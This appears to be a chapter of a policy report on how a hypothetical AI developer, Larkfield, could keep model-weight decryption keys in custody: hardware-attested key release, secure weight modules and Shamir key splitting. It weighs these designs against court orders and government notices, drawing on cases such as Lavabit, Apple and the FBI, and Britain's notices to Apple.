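Larkfield would rarely be unable to decrypt a model that customers are using, because it has to be able to authorise decryption. It could be unable to decrypt an archived model if independent people in several countries each held part of the key. But American courts have little sympathy for a company that arranged its own inability to comply, and such a design would block reasonable orders as well as abusive ones.

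### Releasing the key only to approved hardware

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside protected hardware, released an open standard called Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). It is for developers whose customers want to run a closed model on their own machines. Once the weights have left, such a developer has no technical way to enforce its contract, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains how the standard works in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*:

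1. Larkfield and a custodian sign a manifest. It identifies the weights, lists the hashes of software that may run them and says what evidence the hardware must supply.
2. The customer's machine asks for the key. The custodian's key-release service, called a broker, replies with a random challenge that works only once.
3. The machine's protected hardware signs the challenge together with the hash of its software and a temporary public key.
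4. The broker checks the signatures, whether anyone has revoked the hardware's credentials, and whether the hash is on the list. If everything is in order, it encrypts the model's key so that only that machine can read it.
5. The machine has to renew its permission at set intervals. If the permission lapses, the machine must stop serving the model and wipe the key.

The temporary public key prevents someone from obtaining the decryption key by forwarding another machine's valid evidence. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a similar broker and warns that the design doesn't protect against flaws in the application.

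Siddique acknowledges several limits of WCM. It doesn't stop a program that Larkfield has approved from exporting the weights. The public example runs on an ordinary computer with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 published tests also use made-up processor certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. OPAQUE says it ran the real exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but Help Net Security points out that the broker can't distinguish a genuine hardware key from one an attacker has extracted. WCM therefore seems suitable for an ordinary business customer, but not for a hostile state that has the chips in its own building.

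Anthropic lacks a way to make the Pentagon's copy stop working when a contract ends, and renewal would have given it one. If the key has only ever been inside protected hardware, and the hardware wipes it, the encrypted file left behind is useless. A treaty inspector could count that as deletion, provided the wipe happened. Siddique cautions that a status change in the software doesn't prove the key has left the machine's memory.

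A defence ministry would probably refuse a model that shuts down when a company withholds renewal of its key. The broker's location also matters to a foreign customer, because the Commerce Department could order a broker in the United States to stop renewing foreigners' keys, much as it ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners away from Fable 5. These are inferences, since no government appears to have tested the standard this way.

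### A vault that also runs the model

*AI Security Priorities* proposes a stronger device called a secure weight module, which would store the weights and do all the model's computation inside one tamper-resistant case. Gekker and colleagues explain that today's protected hardware depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system and would accept only a few fixed commands, so engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it is secure.

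They suggest using the modules in national-security work and in verifying agreements between countries. An inspector might be able to work out the maximum number of usable copies by counting the modules. This is an inference, and it holds only if nobody copied the weights before loading them. This design would come closest, of all those so far, to providing evidence of exclusivity.

Most of the module doesn't exist yet. Engineers would need to develop:

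- A chip that can only run models, with write-once memory for the weights and no path for them to leave. This is much harder than building the existing modules that guard encryption keys, because it means putting what is effectively a whole GPU in the case.
- An interface that limits how much each answer reveals about the weights, perhaps by returning only the likeliest tokens or adding noise. Even then, somebody could train an imitation on the model's answers.
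- A case that can withstand a well-resourced state. Leading firms estimate that this would take 18 months to four years.
- A way to update the module and manage its keys. Nobody has decided who should hold them. With current protected hardware, key management falls to the manufacturer by default.

Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is several years from production. It could also make lawsuits harder, because it might hide most of the token probabilities that could otherwise let an expert work without the weights. Larkfield couldn't retrain a model inside the module, so the company would probably keep another copy for development, and a court could demand that copy instead.

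### Splitting the key

Whoever has the whole key is the obvious target for a court order. Larkfield could instead divide the key among several holders, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Suppose the secret is 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 17, which means dividing each result by 17 and keeping only the remainder. Larkfield picks a random multiplier, in this case 3, and uses the line

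f(x) = 5 + 3x.

It gives three holders the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two holders can recover the secret, because two points determine a line. For example, the first and third holders see that the value rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step. They subtract 3 from 8 to get the value at x = 0, which is the secret, 5.

One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. The first holder knows that the line has the value 8 at x = 1, but each possible secret from 0 to 16 fits that value with exactly one multiplier. A secret of 6 would need a multiplier of 2, and a secret of 16 would need 9, since 16 + 9 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Larkfield chose the multiplier at random, so all 17 secrets are equally likely.

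For a real 256-bit key, Larkfield would use a prime larger than 2²⁵⁶. To require three holders instead of two, it would use a curve with an x² term. The secrecy doesn't depend on any unsolved mathematical problem, so the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 couldn't help someone with too few shares recover the key. They might, however, affect the channels that carry the shares.

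Requiring only some of the shares to recover the key also protects against loss. Suppose each of five holders has a 10% chance of losing its share over thirty years, independently of the others. The chance that the archive becomes unreadable is a little under 1% if any three holders can recover the key, and 41% if Larkfield needs all five.

Splitting the key does not protect the weights if a complete copy of the key exists elsewhere. A copy could remain on the machine that created the key or on the machine where the holders later combine their shares, so Larkfield should use protected hardware for both steps. It would also have to destroy every unencrypted copy of the weights, which outsiders cannot easily confirm.

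### Lavabit's five keys

Lavabit was an American email company with about 400,000 users. In June 2013, a court allowed the FBI to collect information about one user's messages, such as who sent them and when, but not their contents. Lavabit protected its traffic with only five pairs of keys, which all its customers shared. As Judge Agee explains in *In re Under Seal* (2014), a key that exposed the suspect's traffic could therefore expose every customer's.

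Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, resisted for almost six weeks. He offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it after 60 days, or earlier if his schedule allowed. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and couldn't check what he gave it. On August 1, a judge ordered him to hand over the keys by the next afternoon. Levison delivered an 11-page printout in 4-point type, most of it illegible. The judge imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day. Two days later Levison supplied usable keys, and he closed the company. By then the FBI had permanently lost six weeks of data.

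The appeals court upheld the penalties in 2014 but didn't decide whether the surveillance statute lets the government demand keys, according to Just Security. *United States v. Lavabit* (Homan and Kincaid, 2013) reports that Lavabit had made only a one-sentence objection in the lower court, which wasn't enough to preserve the argument. The case is therefore a weak precedent for the government's power to demand keys, but better evidence that a company can do little once a judge knows it has them.

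Larkfield could avoid Lavabit's worst problem by encrypting each model under a different key, so that complying with an order about one model wouldn't expose the rest. It should also propose an alternative to handing over a key early and include a way for the other side to check the results, unlike Levison, whose offer came late and included no such check.

### The FBI's request for new software

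In February 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple didn't have the key, because the phone's encryption depended on a passcode that Apple didn't know. The order instead required Apple to write software that would let the FBI guess passcodes without delays and without the phone erasing itself. Only Apple could do this, because iPhones accept only system software that Apple has signed.

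Apple refused, arguing that a court couldn't force it to weaken its own product. Later that month, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn rejected a similar government request in a drug case. The FBI dropped the San Bernardino case in March after someone else unlocked the phone, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

With a design like WCM, Larkfield would be in much the same position as Apple. It might not have the model's key, but it could sign a new manifest that approved a program with an export function, and the broker would then release the key to that program. Requiring an independent custodian to sign as well would make this harder, since a court would need to order both to sign.

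Larkfield's objection would be weaker than Apple's in one respect. Apple estimated that producing its software would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. Larkfield would already have to sign a new manifest whenever it updated its serving software, so a judge might see one more signature as a small burden. Larkfield could still argue that the resulting readable copy of the weights would be far more dangerous than one unlocked phone.

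### Britain's notices to Apple

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the government can issue a technical capability notice. Liberty (2026), a civil-rights group challenging these notices, describes them as secret orders that make a company change its services so the authorities can use their surveillance powers.

In January 2025, the British government gave Apple a notice about Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts iCloud backups with keys that only the user has. The notice covered users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Apple encryption legal challenge heard behind closed doors* (2025). Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users the next month. Without it, Apple keeps the keys to their backups and can answer legal requests for the data, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*. The government therefore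 gained potential access to these backups, even though Apple says it has never built a backdoor.

The US government objected, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Britain reportedly issued another notice that September, limited to British users. EFF, an American digital-rights group, said the limit didn't make the new order any better (EFF, 2025).

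The tribunal that hears surveillance cases dismissed Apple's first legal challenge because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. On November 19, the tribunal ruled that the parties may publicly confirm that Apple received a notice. According to *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026), it found that the government had already abandoned its policy of secrecy, partly by letting Apple brief American officials.

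The tribunal hasn't yet decided whether the notice is lawful. The judges record that the parties expect a hearing in the first half of 2027 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). According to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*, Apple argues that Britain can't order interception abroad or dictate which security features a company offers. The exact wording of the notice is still secret, and British users still don't have the feature.

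These powers cover communications, so they fit Larkfield's customer conversations better than its weights. But the dispute shows that when a company designs a system it can't open, a government can order a different design. Britain also has an older law that lets the authorities demand the key to encrypted material they have lawfully obtained. Refusing can lead to two years in prison, or five in a national-security case.

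Secrecy would cause a separate problem for a registry. Two members of Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general but not Congress. If Larkfield received a secret order for its key, it might be unable to tell a treaty inspector that its custody had changed. A treaty should therefore require governments to disclose such orders to the inspectors.

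### Models in service and archived models

It would be misleading for Larkfield to say it can't decrypt a deployed model, because it does so every time it starts a new server or updates its software. Even if no employee ever sees the key, the company runs a process that releases it, and a judge could order the company to use that process for an opponent's expert.

Larkfield might not need to open an archived model for decades. If it encrypted the only remaining copy and gave five independent holders one share of the key each, with three shares needed to decrypt the model, Larkfield couldn't decrypt it alone. A court would ask whether Larkfield could tell the holders what to do. Employees, subsidiaries and outside lawyers normally follow the company's instructions. A contract that let Larkfield recall the shares would also give it control. To be independent, the holders would need their own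 written duties about when to release a share, and Larkfield would have to be unable to change them.

A rule that holders must ignore any request made under a court order might not protect Larkfield from contempt. American courts have ruled on similar clauses in offshore trusts. In *FTC v. Affordable Media* (1999), a couple accused of running a fraudulent investment scheme had money in a Cook Islands trust. When a court ordered them to bring it back, the trust's terms removed them as trustees and the foreign trustee refused to pay. The Ninth Circuit upheld a finding of contempt because they had kept other powers over the trust. In a 2002 bankruptcy case, *In re Lawrence*, another appeals court held that a debtor couldn't rely on an inability to comply that he had created himself, and he spent more than six years in jail.

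Both cases were about people hiding money, so they are only a rough guide. As with other technical protections, the timing and purpose of the split would matter, and a late split could also lead to sanctions for lost evidence.

### No privilege for companies

The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves. Since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court has denied corporations this protection, partly because the state creates them and grants their powers, and may inspect how they use those powers. Larkfield therefore can't withhold a key on the ground that the weights would incriminate the company.

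An employee usually can't withhold the key on the company's behalf either. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a person who keeps a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate that person, although prosecutors can't tell the jury who produced them. The same rule would probably cover a key stored on a company device.

The law is less clear about a passphrase that exists only in an employee's memory. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), the Court held that a union official didn't have to testify about where missing records were if his answers might incriminate him. State courts disagree about whether suspects have to reveal their phone passcodes. But the privilege against self-incrimination would help only an employee who was personally at risk of prosecution. Most of Larkfield's engineers wouldn't be, so the privilege would be a poor basis for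 a custody system.

### Keys in several countries

Suppose Larkfield's five holders are in the United States, Switzerland, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. Even two governments working together could not force three of them to act. Holders at different companies in one country would give far less protection, because one court could order them all to comply.

An American court could still order Larkfield to ask the foreign holders for their shares, and punish it if it didn't try. Foreign law wouldn't necessarily excuse Larkfield. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company suing in the United States couldn't produce certain bank records without breaking Swiss law. The Supreme Court held that the judge shouldn't have dismissed the lawsuit, because the company had tried in good faith to produce the records and hadn't caused its own inability to do so. Larkfield would struggle to make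 the same argument if it had chosen Switzerland for its secrecy laws.

Since a 1987 case about a French aircraft maker, American judges have weighed several factors when foreign law forbids disclosure, including how important and specific the request is, whether the information originated in the United States, whether there is another way to get it, and each country's interests. If Larkfield trained its model in California, the information's American origin would count against it. The availability of a supervised test might count in its favour.

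The location of the encrypted file matters less than who holds the key. Even under the CLOUD Act, a cloud company that stores encrypted weights without the key can hand over only the encrypted weights. Agreements with other countries under the Act can't require providers to be able to decrypt data.

Key splitting also doesn't help Larkfield when two governments give it opposite orders. In August 2025, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission warned technology companies that weakening Americans' encryption at a foreign government's request might break American law. A company that received a British notice covering American users could face penalties whichever government it obeyed. The two governments would have to settle the conflict, as they appear to have partly done for Apple. For model weights, a treaty could name the authorities that may open an archive and bar member states from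 making competing demands.

### The case against defeating lawful orders

A model may be the best evidence of what it did. If a retired model had given advice that led to deaths, the victims' families might need to test it, and if the holders refused every court, the families would have only Larkfield's account. The FBI's six weeks of lost data show that delay alone can destroy evidence, though an archived model would still exist when the dispute ended.

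Encryption that even the developer couldn't undo would also block audits. Gekker and colleagues argue that companies shouldn't be able to veto security assessments by citing proprietary concerns, and suggest safeguards such as assessors with security clearances and strict rules for handling data. A developer that couldn't give the European Commission access to its model would risk a fine and perhaps an order to withdraw the model.

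Governments may respond by banning the design. New British users lost Apple's Advanced Data Protection even though Britain didn't formally ban it. A government that considered a model dangerous would probably be less patient about weights that no official could examine than about people's photos.

Defenders of such designs reply, with good reason, that if Larkfield can open its archive for any official with a valid-looking order, it can also open it for an abusive government that has taken over the courts. This is a strong argument for putting the key beyond the reach of any single country, but a weaker one for refusing every country.

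For an archive, the best compromise seems to be to allow the key to be used only under supervision. The holders' rules could say that they will release their shares of the key after a fair hearing, but only into protected hardware that runs an agreed test and then wipes the key. The court would get findings without anyone getting a copy. Some judges would want more, as Judge Stein did when he affirmed the order for all 20 million ChatGPT conversations rather than let OpenAI search them, but Larkfield could still offer them something more useful than a claim that it can't comply.

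The holders should rehearse the procedure about once a year on a harmless test. If one of them has lost a share, any three of the others can replace it. If Larkfield discovers only during a lawsuit that three shares are missing, nobody can recover the model, and the opposing side will probably accuse Larkfield of planning the loss.
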